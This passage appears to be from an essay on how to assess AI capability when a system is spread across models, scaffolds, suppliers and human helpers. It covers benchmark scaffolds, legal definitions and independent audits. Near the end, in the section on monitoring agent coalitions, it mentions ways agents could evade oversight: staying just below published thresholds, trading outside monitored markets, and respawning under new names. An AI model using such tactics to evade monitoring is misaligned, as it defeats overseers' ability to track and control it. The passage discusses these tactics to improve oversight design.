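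Now suppose the checker notices that the company changed its accounting year, which makes the draft's comparison with last year meaningless. The checker discards the plan, picks different filings and tells the orchestrator what D should compute and in which order. A person is then coordinating the work, so B's team fails the condition on this job, even if AI still writes every sentence of the report.

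The difference between these cases is who decides what to do next, not how large the correction is. Correcting the minus sign might turn a profit into a loss and reverse the report's conclusion, while the new plan might lead to much the same conclusion as the old one. A checker could also write that the comparison is unsound and leave the orchestrator to find a remedy. That is probably still narrow work, but an orchestrator that never notices such problems itself is relying on a person for an important part of general intelligence.

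Read strictly, the condition would exclude B's service because the bank chose the objective, and most other AI products because they wait for somebody's instructions. A more useful reading is that the collective must set its own intermediate objectives once somebody has placed an order. Even so, the condition is hard to reconcile with another passage in the same paper, where Tomašev and colleagues describe a mature agent economy in which "the primary human role is orchestration and verification". The condition could allow for people who only verify results, but not for people who orchestrate, unless "orchestration" means something looser than dividing up the work, such as choosing which services to run.

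A larger gap is that the condition limits each piece of human work more clearly than the total. An AI dispatcher could send every task in every domain to a human specialist, keep each request narrow and stay in charge throughout. This system would be little more than Mechanical Turk, which the Levels of AGI grid classes as non-AI. An assessor can close this gap by counting the domains that a collective passes only with human work. B's team needs a person for one kind of task out of five, so its results still support a substantial claim about the AI, but they would support almost none if it needed people for all five.

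### Agents that hire people

RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people through the Model Context Protocol. It holds the payment until the work is done and advertises more than 787,000 profiles. Its suggested jobs include inspecting a shopfront and collecting a package.

The best-documented jobs are odd. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a person in Budapest who earned $70 for standing in a square for two hours with a sign reading "An AI hired me for this job." The idea came from Peter Weiler, a Hungarian artist who wanted to try the platform. Another person earned €9 for walking slowly in circles in front of Porto City Hall for ten minutes and filming it, without learning why.

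People post most of the listings. Iman YeckehZaare, a postdoctoral researcher at MIT, analysed 779 of them and found 676 labelled as posted by a human, 72 by an agent and 31 by "other". Nobody can verify the labels from public data. The founder, Alexander Liteplo, also told Pérez Colomé that most listings come from humans, who run or use agents.

The Porto job was very narrow and physical, and the walker decided almost nothing. It would fit the weaker sense well if an agent had thought of it, but the listing doesn't show who did. Even an accurate "agent" label wouldn't settle this, since a person may have told the agent what to advertise. Only about half of the jobs on the site require a body, and marketing campaigns and creative tasks are among the most common. The marketplace is good evidence that an orchestrator like B's could buy a phone call, but weak evidence that AI collectives already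 set their own objectives and hire people to do what they can't.

### When a checker makes the result worse

Including a hired caller can only help B on phone calls, because the AI cannot make them. A checker works on tasks that the AI has already attempted, and can spoil good work as well as repair bad work. Let *a* be the share of tasks the AI gets right alone, *r* the share of its errors that the checker repairs, and *h* the share of its correct results that the checker spoils. The final success rate is

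*a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*r*.

Suppose a checker repairs half of an AI's errors (*r* = 0.5) and spoils 5% of its correct results (*h* = 0.05). An AI that is right 60% of the time rises to 77% with this checker, enough to cross a 70% pass mark. An AI that is right 95% of the time falls to about 93%. The break-even accuracy is *r*/(*r* + *h*), or about 91% here, and the checker makes any AI above that less accurate.

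Experiments with real people show a similar pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). It beat people alone on average, so a company that compares its AI-assisted staff only with unassisted staff will usually see an improvement and may miss cases where the AI alone would have done better.

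Whether the combination beat both people and the AI working alone depended on which of the two was better at the task. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the combination 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Combinations did significantly better on tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, than on tasks that required a decision, where they did worse than the better of the two alone.

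The experiments come from papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, so they predate every model now in wide use. AI has since overtaken people on many more tasks. If the pattern still holds, human checkers will lower scores more often than they did in these experiments, though people may also have become better at judging when an AI is wrong. So including people in the system doesn't always help the seller's case. The person from E could increase B's breadth by making phone calls and still reduce its depth on calculation.

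### Skill that the designers supply

A designer's help is less visible because it comes before the test. The AI researcher François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that high skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence. Developers who can build in unlimited knowledge or use unlimited training data can make a system highly skilled at any number of tasks without enabling it to handle anything new. Much of the intelligence behind that skill belongs to the developers.

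Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. Without the weights that the full definition gives to different tasks and levels of skill, the contribution of one task is roughly

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Priors are what the system has before it starts learning the task, including anything its developers wrote in. Experience is what it encounters while learning, and generalisation difficulty measures how far the test goes beyond both. Suppose B's engineers write a rule for every line that can appear in an American company's accounts. B's system will read those accounts very well, but its priors are huge and the test contains little that is new, so the fraction is close to zero. A system that learned how to treat leases from two examples would score far higher for the same correct report.

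*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply in dialogue form, accepts that efficiency in acquiring skills is one sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it. Another difficulty is that A's model also owes its skill to people, since it learned from text they wrote. Chollet's measure counts this as experience, so a skill moved from the scaffold into the model's training must still be accounted for. A customer who wants reports on American companies has no reason to care where the skill came from, but the argument matters when somebody infers from those reports that the system could do other things.

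Chollet co-founded ARC Prize, which defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When ARC Prize launched its ARC-AGI-3 games in March 2026, it excluded custom scaffolds from the official leaderboard. The Decoder reported that ARC Prize wanted to measure the AI's intelligence, not that of the people who had built a system for the test. An experiment with Duke University showed why this distinction matters, as Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-crafted harness but 0% on an unfamiliar one.

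ARC Prize has since loosened its testing policy to allow scores from an adapter with the provider's own memory features, as well as from the standard harness. Extra tools such as code execution are off unless the published settings include them. Hand-built scaffolds go on the separate *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which accepts only general-purpose, reproducible systems. Developers report most of those scores themselves, although ARC Prize may verify an exceptional open-source entry.

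*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the official scores below, which are from December 2026. The last row is from July and uses the public games, so it is not directly comparable with the others.

| Model | Without the extra scaffold | With it | What the extra scaffold adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | Provider's memory features |
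| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | Provider's memory features |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 95.4% | A hand-built method of play |

The hand-built method is Schema, which Zeng, Wang and colleagues designed to make a model work like a physicist (*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, 2026). The model writes a program that describes how the game works, tests the program against what has happened so far, and plans its moves inside it. Part of the gain came from second attempts, because the researchers reran every game that scored below 80, using a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result. Schema leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the rest of the improvement came from the method.

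How much of this improvement should count as human skill depends on what the scaffold contains. A harness that contains the solution to one game gives the model its designers' answers. Schema gives the model a method, but the model still has to discover each game's rules. The provider adapters contain even less human strategy, because they mainly help a model keep track of its earlier reasoning. The 30-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI's engineers solved the games for it.

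Sometimes the model builds part of the scaffold itself. ARC Prize also ran the earlier GPT-6 Astra in a research harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, another for combat, and a third to predict patrol movements. Chollet's objection to developer-supplied skill does not apply to programs the system wrote during the test. ARC Prize still treats the PRO-LONG results as the joint performance of a model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no such tools.

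### Who found the CRISPR-like enzymes?

A scientific dispute in September 2026 was about how much people had guided a large group of AI agents. Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted to edit genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system does.

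Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called Anthropic's "Claude-led" CRISPR-like discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested (Hunt, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026). Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot read them (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

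The agents all ran on one company's models rather than several suppliers', but the human roles are the same. If the biologists asked only for new enzyme systems, they were users. If they told the agents which gene clusters to examine, they did part of the orchestrator's work. If they picked one promising result out of hundreds, they were checkers, and their judgement may have mattered more than anything the agents did. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since Anthropic sells Claude and the Copenhagen team wants credit for its own work. Outsiders cannot tell which roles the biologists played without a record of who decided what.

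### Remove, replace or record

The simplest way to measure a person's contribution is to remove the person and run the same tasks again. Without the person from E, B's service drops from five kinds of task to four. An assessor can remove most of a user's help by allowing one request and no follow-ups. An assessor can't remove the designers from code they have already written, but can get a similar effect by setting tasks the designers could not have foreseen, as the Duke experiment did.

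Removing a person can exaggerate their importance. If B's software waits for somebody to click "approve" before it sends a report, removing that person drops the score to zero, even though the click requires no skill. Replacing the person with a novice avoids this problem. The novice should be able to read, use a phone and follow instructions, but know nothing about accounting.

Suppose B's service succeeds on 90% of tasks with an expert checker and 60% with none. If it reaches 86% with a novice, most of the 30-point gain comes from having any person there, and the AI is supplying the expertise. If it reaches only 65% with a novice, the expert checker is supplying most of the expertise. The same test works for users. If a search for new enzymes succeeds only when a specialist writes the request, much of the success is due to the specialist. To test this fairly, an assessor would need a discovery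 that biologists had made but not yet published or shared with the AI.

The weaker sense depends on who was in charge, which neither test shows. To find out, B could log every human decision, what the orchestrator had proposed, and what changed as a result. Suppose the checker corrected figures in 18 of 20 reports and rewrote the plan in the other two. B's team would then meet the coordination condition in 18 of the 20 jobs, and the assessor should have decided beforehand whether that is enough. Replaying the other two jobs with the orchestrator's original plan would show whether the checker needed to intervene.

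Logs can omit human choices made outside the job. If a laboratory starts forty searches and publishes the one that worked, the log of that search may show no human guidance, although somebody chose it. The assessor therefore needs the logs of the failed searches too.

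## Who can assess a system whose parts belong to different parties?

B can log its checker's decisions, but not what happens inside C's parser or D's agent. Each party involved in the bank's report holds only some of the evidence an assessor would need.

| Party | Can see | Can test | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The inside of its model, and B's requests if the contract allows | The model with or without A's tools, including unreleased versions | The model, its tools and its hidden settings |
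| B | Every message that passes through its scaffold | The whole service in its current form | The scaffold, the suppliers and the checker's instructions |
| C | The filings it receives and the inside of its parser | The parser | The parser |
| D | The table it receives and the inside of its agent | The agent | The agent, including any model or supplier behind it |
| Checker from E | The draft and the filings | Single drafts | The draft |
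| The bank | Its own request and the finished report | The service, by ordering reports | The request, or the firm it buys from |

B is in the best position to assess the whole service, but nobody can test some of the most important combinations in advance. Before a release, A has the new model but not B's scaffold, C's parser or D's agent, while B has access to those but not to the new model. Nobody can test the full combination until A releases the model, and B's customers can start using it that same day.

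Testing the service's full capabilities raises the same problem. A can run its model without the safeguards that make it refuse some requests, but B can only buy the version with them. An outside assessor could run the test if A lent it the model without safeguards and B gave it access to the service, but every supplier would have to agree. Even then, D might have a supplier that neither B nor the assessor knows about.

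### Parts that change or disappear

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (July 2026) recommends that evaluators testing a whole application access it the way its users do, and reproduce its tools, guardrails, filters and memory. The test environment should imitate outside services faithfully without affecting the live ones.

For B's service, an assessor could record C's tables and D's ratios and replay them during the test. This works as long as the orchestrator makes the same requests as before. If a new version of A's model also requests the footnotes from C, the assessor has no recording of them. A live connection to C avoids this problem, but the results may then reflect any changes C has made since the last test.

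Singapore AISI also suggests testing components separately when a system does badly, for example to see whether private data leaks while an agent is using a tool or only in its final output. B can do this for its own scaffold. For C and D, it can only compare inputs with outputs, because the suppliers may treat the rest as confidential.

Changes without notice are harder to handle than secrecy. Suppose A, B, C and D each update their part about once every eight weeks, at random times. The chance that nobody has changed anything after *t* weeks is

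e^(−4*t*/8).

The chance that the service is unchanged is 61% after one week and 37% after two, so if an assessment takes two weeks, the service will probably have changed by the end.

Suppliers can reduce this problem by keeping old versions available under fixed names. Singapore AISI also advises monitoring after release, with a set of tests that evaluators can rerun. But a short set will detect only large changes. If B's service succeeds on 84% of tasks, its score on a 50-task set will typically vary by about five percentage points by chance, which could hide a real decline of the same size.

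Neither remedy helps with a team that exists for one task, because by the time an assessor has chosen the tests, the orchestrator has paid the sellers and the team has dissolved. The assessor can still send the orchestrator a few hundred jobs over several weeks and report how the results vary, but this measures how the orchestrator hires rather than how any particular team performs.

### Models and systems in European law

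The EU AI Act puts separate duties on providers of general-purpose AI models and providers of AI systems. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. This test depends on the amount of computation used in training and the type of output, so it does not require anyone to measure the model's breadth.

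In the running example, when A sells its model with its own search and code tools, it has the duties for both the model and the system, because, as PPC Land reports, a provider that builds its own model into a system must meet both. When B builds a service around A's model, A keeps the duties for the model and B becomes responsible for the system. The one exception is when A has explicitly excluded the EU market and B brings the model there anyway. B then becomes the model's provider, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains, and would be responsible for a model whose internals it cannot see.

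A company that modifies somebody else's model can also become its provider, but only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. According to Slaughter and May, if the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for ordinary general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk. A modifier who becomes a provider has duties only for the modification. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional.

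Training compute is a poor indicator of what a scaffold does. B's scaffold uses none, so it can never reach the one-third threshold, even though scaffolds have tripled some models' scores on ARC-AGI-3. The trained part of TRINITY's coordinator was tiny, yet the system's score depended heavily on it. A lawyer could argue that the Act's rules for systems deal with this, since B has changed the system and not the model. But those rules depend mostly on what a system is for, and a service could become much more general without changing its stated purpose.

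The rules on versions have a similar gap. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the guidelines treat the original provider's later changes as part of the same model's life, never as a new model. This usefully keeps A responsible throughout. But a model's abilities can change while its legal name stays the same, so an assessor also needs a version number.

### Three American laws with one template

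California, New York and Illinois regulate developers of "frontier models". California's law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10²⁶ operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Developers of frontier models must publish a transparency report with each new model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

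The law's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for "combination with other software". Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from such a combination if the frontier model did not materially contribute to it, which implies that the harm counts if the model did. However, the duties fall on the model's developer, so B, which trains no models, has none.

The compute threshold applies to each model separately. Twenty models that each took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train would together reach ten times the threshold, but the law would cover none of them. California's legislators anticipated part of this problem, noting that models from smaller companies might later pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. From 2027, a state department must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year. It must consider whether outsiders can verify who falls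 under them, but it is only required to review the definitions of models and their developers.

Illinois's law and New York's amended RAISE Act use the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois adds a yearly independent audit of large developers. Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audits begin in 2028, the auditor may read unredacted documents, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, so the audit need not include a new test of what the models can do.

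That text also defines a "person" to include a group of people or organisations "acting in concert". A frontier developer is a person who trains a frontier model, so the definition would cover several firms that trained one together, but not firms that connected finished products, such as B and its suppliers.

These laws apply to any developer whose models people in the three states can use, but they cover few models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful exceed the threshold, with projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

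### What developers add to the model before testing

Developers' own safety frameworks cover somewhat more than the bare model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 called for tests with the best scaffolds available at the time. In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind aimed to equip a model with scaffolding so that the tests would also cover systems others were likely to build from it. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 accounted for the resources a realistic attacker would have, including scaffolding and fine-tuning. Companies revise these documents often, so later editions may differ.

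The three approaches lead to different tests. The best available scaffold might be one that no customer uses. A forecast of likely systems comes closest to B's service, but A would have to guess what B will build. An attacker's resources matter for misuse but have little to do with whether a system is general. In all three approaches, the developer adds parts it can obtain to its own model, so A would be testing an imitation of B's team.

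California's law does not settle which approach to follow. The ten subjects that a large developer's framework must cover include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, outside assessors and risks from internal use, but not tools or scaffolds.

### When the unit is nearly a whole company

In November 2026 METR published an assessment with a much wider boundary, covering how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. That depends on how the company's models, staff, computers and internal software work together, so METR could not have determined it by testing a single model.

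According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied benchmark results, training compute, staff numbers and records of AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the analysis.

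METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

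The choice of which models to include affected this result too. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's own models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump. An assessor without access to unreleased models might therefore have missed the acceleration.

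Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes METR's new access as "employee-like", but Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic could also remove any non-public information from the published text. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the material could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the central points.

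Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had proposed measuring this division, along with the share of research that AI performs and how well people oversee the company's agents. METR has acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions.

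Anthropic could at least grant this access by itself. A similar study of B's team would need permission from A, B, C, D and E, and each might want its own right to redact. If their parts changed as often as in the calculation above, the service would have less than a 1% chance of staying the same for eleven weeks. The evaluator's independence would also be harder to establish, since an evaluator with no ties to A might have C as a client.

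### Does any arrangement cover the open network?

| Arrangement | Unit | B's team | Open network |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | One model | Covers A's model, and any such model behind C or D | Each such model separately |
| EU rules for AI systems | A system with a provider | Covers it with B as provider, if its use brings duties | Separate products only |
| Laws of California, New York and Illinois | One very large model and its developer | Covers A's model if it is large enough | Each such model separately |
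| Developers' safety frameworks | The developer's own model, often with a scaffold | A can test an imitation | No |
| Singapore AISI's guidance | An application in its real setting | Yes, if B gives access | Only one entry point at a time |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | One company's research operation | No single company could grant access | No |

None of these arrangements covers a network with no single provider. Each requires someone responsible for the unit who can give the assessor access, respond to the regulator or correct the fault. The method in Singapore AISI's guidance comes closest, because an evaluator can send tasks to a network without knowing what is inside it. But the guidance is voluntary, and Singapore AISI acknowledges that results from different deployments are hard to compare without shared reporting standards.

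### Finding the coalitions worth testing

Tomašev and colleagues propose monitoring the network itself for coalitions, which are groups of agents that work together on a task. A marketplace of 1,000 agents contains about 41 billion possible coalitions of four, so nobody can test them all. Monitors would instead focus on the coalitions that actually form and track the hardest tasks the most capable ones can complete.

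To find intelligence cores, they would study the interaction graph, which shows agents as points and the exchanges between them as lines, and look for groups whose members keep exchanging frequently for months. They would be especially concerned if such a group also began to accumulate resources and suddenly got better at solving problems.

Suppose a monitor has twelve weeks of records from the market around B. B's orchestrator exchanged messages with C's parser and D's agent every week, and with 300 other sellers in one week each. If the monitor keeps only pairs active in at least ten weeks, the orchestrator, parser and agent remain. Simon similarly looked for groups with stronger links inside than outside. An assessor can then send that group a broad set of tasks.

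The graph alone is weak evidence of ability, since two payroll programs that exchange records every night would also look like a stable core. The method can also miss a real core. If D deletes its agent each week and starts a copy under a new name, no pair that includes D lasts longer than a week. C sends only one table per report, so a monitor that measures the volume of data might overlook C even though it is essential.

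For these reasons the proposal needs a great deal of data:

- a permanent identifier for every agent, which ties it and any agents it creates to a legal owner
- logs of prompts, tool calls and the state of the environment, in a form that nobody can alter afterwards
- a record of what each agent can do, so that monitors can see which abilities complement each other

The first two would also help investigators trace a harmful result back to the agents that produced it. But the data is sensitive, since the bank's prompts might reveal which company it plans to buy and a clinic's might identify patients. A monitor could look for cores using only records of who contacted whom, when and how often, and ask for message contents only after finding something suspicious. That would protect more secrets, but it would not show whether the group's abilities were growing.

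Tomašev and colleagues designed their scheme for a controlled market, in which agents must register before they enter and must use monitored gateways to reach the outside world. Today's open network has neither requirement, and agents could avoid monitoring by trading there instead. Monitors would also have to keep some of their thresholds secret, because capable agents would learn to stay just below any published ones. Whoever ran the central registry would have considerable power, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI itself, might capture it. The scheme could identify a network's most capable groups if somebody built the market it requires, which nobody has yet done on a large scale.

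### The smallest set of parts that could do harm

Testing for general capability requires a different system boundary from testing for dangerous capability. A network that fails four of the five kinds of task in the running example could still be capable of terrible harm, and B's service could be harmless even if it passed all five. The American laws likewise define catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from particular kinds of conduct, regardless of how broad the system's capabilities are.

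Crossing a capability threshold is different from being judged dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Models that are each safe when tested alone can be combined to cause harm. The useful unit for assessing danger may therefore be a minimal set of parts sufficient for the harm. A set is sufficient if someone who controls its parts could cause the harm, and minimal if removing any one part would make it insufficient.

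A network can have several minimal sufficient sets, and listing them all is more useful than finding only the smallest. Suppose a network has five parts, P, Q, R, S and T, and its minimal sufficient sets are {P, Q} and {P, R, S}. An assessor who found only the first set might recommend restricting Q, which would leave the second intact. Restricting P would disrupt both sets, and restricting T would affect neither.

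California's phrase "materially contribute" could also be read using minimal sets, so that a model contributes if removing it from a set makes the harm impossible. Courts may prefer another reading, particularly where ten other models could have taken its place.

Compiling the list of dangerous sets is difficult because the number of possible sets grows quickly, from 31 with five parts to more than a million with twenty. Monitoring the interaction graph narrows the search to combinations already in use, but it can miss a new one assembled by a malicious person. The definition also assumes that adding parts never makes a set less dangerous, which is false for a safety filter. Assessors should therefore leave out parts that a malicious user could remove. They also have to state how skilled they assume that user is, because an expert may need fewer parts than a novice.

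### A nested report for B's service

An assessor who cannot settle on one boundary can write a nested report, which gives a score for each of several boundaries, lists the parts that stayed fixed during the test, and names the party answerable for the result. That party vouches for the scores and announces when a part changes, but is not necessarily liable if the report misleads an investor.

The scores below continue the invented results for the five kinds of task.

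| Boundary | Kinds of task passed | Parts held fixed | Party answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 1 of 5 | The version and settings of A's model | A |
| Model with built-in tools | 3 of 5 | Those, and A's search and code tools | A |
| Orchestrator with the agents it calls | 4 of 5 | All of the above, B's scaffold, C's parser and D's agent | B |
| That team with its people | 5 of 5 | All of the above, and the checker's qualifications, instructions and time limit | B |
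| Open network | 4 or 5, depending on the entry point | The entry points, the rules for admitting sellers, the budget and the test dates | Nobody for the whole |

A reader who thinks people should not count as part of the system can stop at the third row. A regulator interested in A's next release can use the second row. If B has to publish the whole table, it can no longer pick a different boundary for each audience.

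The report would take a lot of work. With 40 tasks of each kind, a success rate near 70% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, which is too wide to tell whether the system clears a pass mark of 70%. Using 200 tasks of each kind reduces the margin to about 6 points, but requires 1,000 tasks per boundary and 5,000 for the whole table. If the checker spends 20 minutes on each task in the fourth row, that row alone takes about 330 hours of human work.

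The wider rows also go out of date sooner. A new version of A's model invalidates the first four rows, and the fifth too if the network uses that model. A new parser from C doesn't affect the first two. If each firm updates its part every eight weeks, the bare model's score lasts eight weeks on average, but the third row's score lasts only two. B could save money by fully testing only the rows just before and after the verdict changes, and rerunning a small sample of tasks for the others.

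The tests would also burden C and D, which would have to keep old versions running during the tests, announce updates and perhaps reveal to competitors how much their products add. This would be harder for a small parser company than for A, and Tomašev and colleagues recommend that disclosure rules take a firm's size into account. The bank might pay for the third and fourth rows because they describe what it buys. No firm has an obvious commercial reason to pay for the fifth, so a public body or the marketplaces would probably have to.
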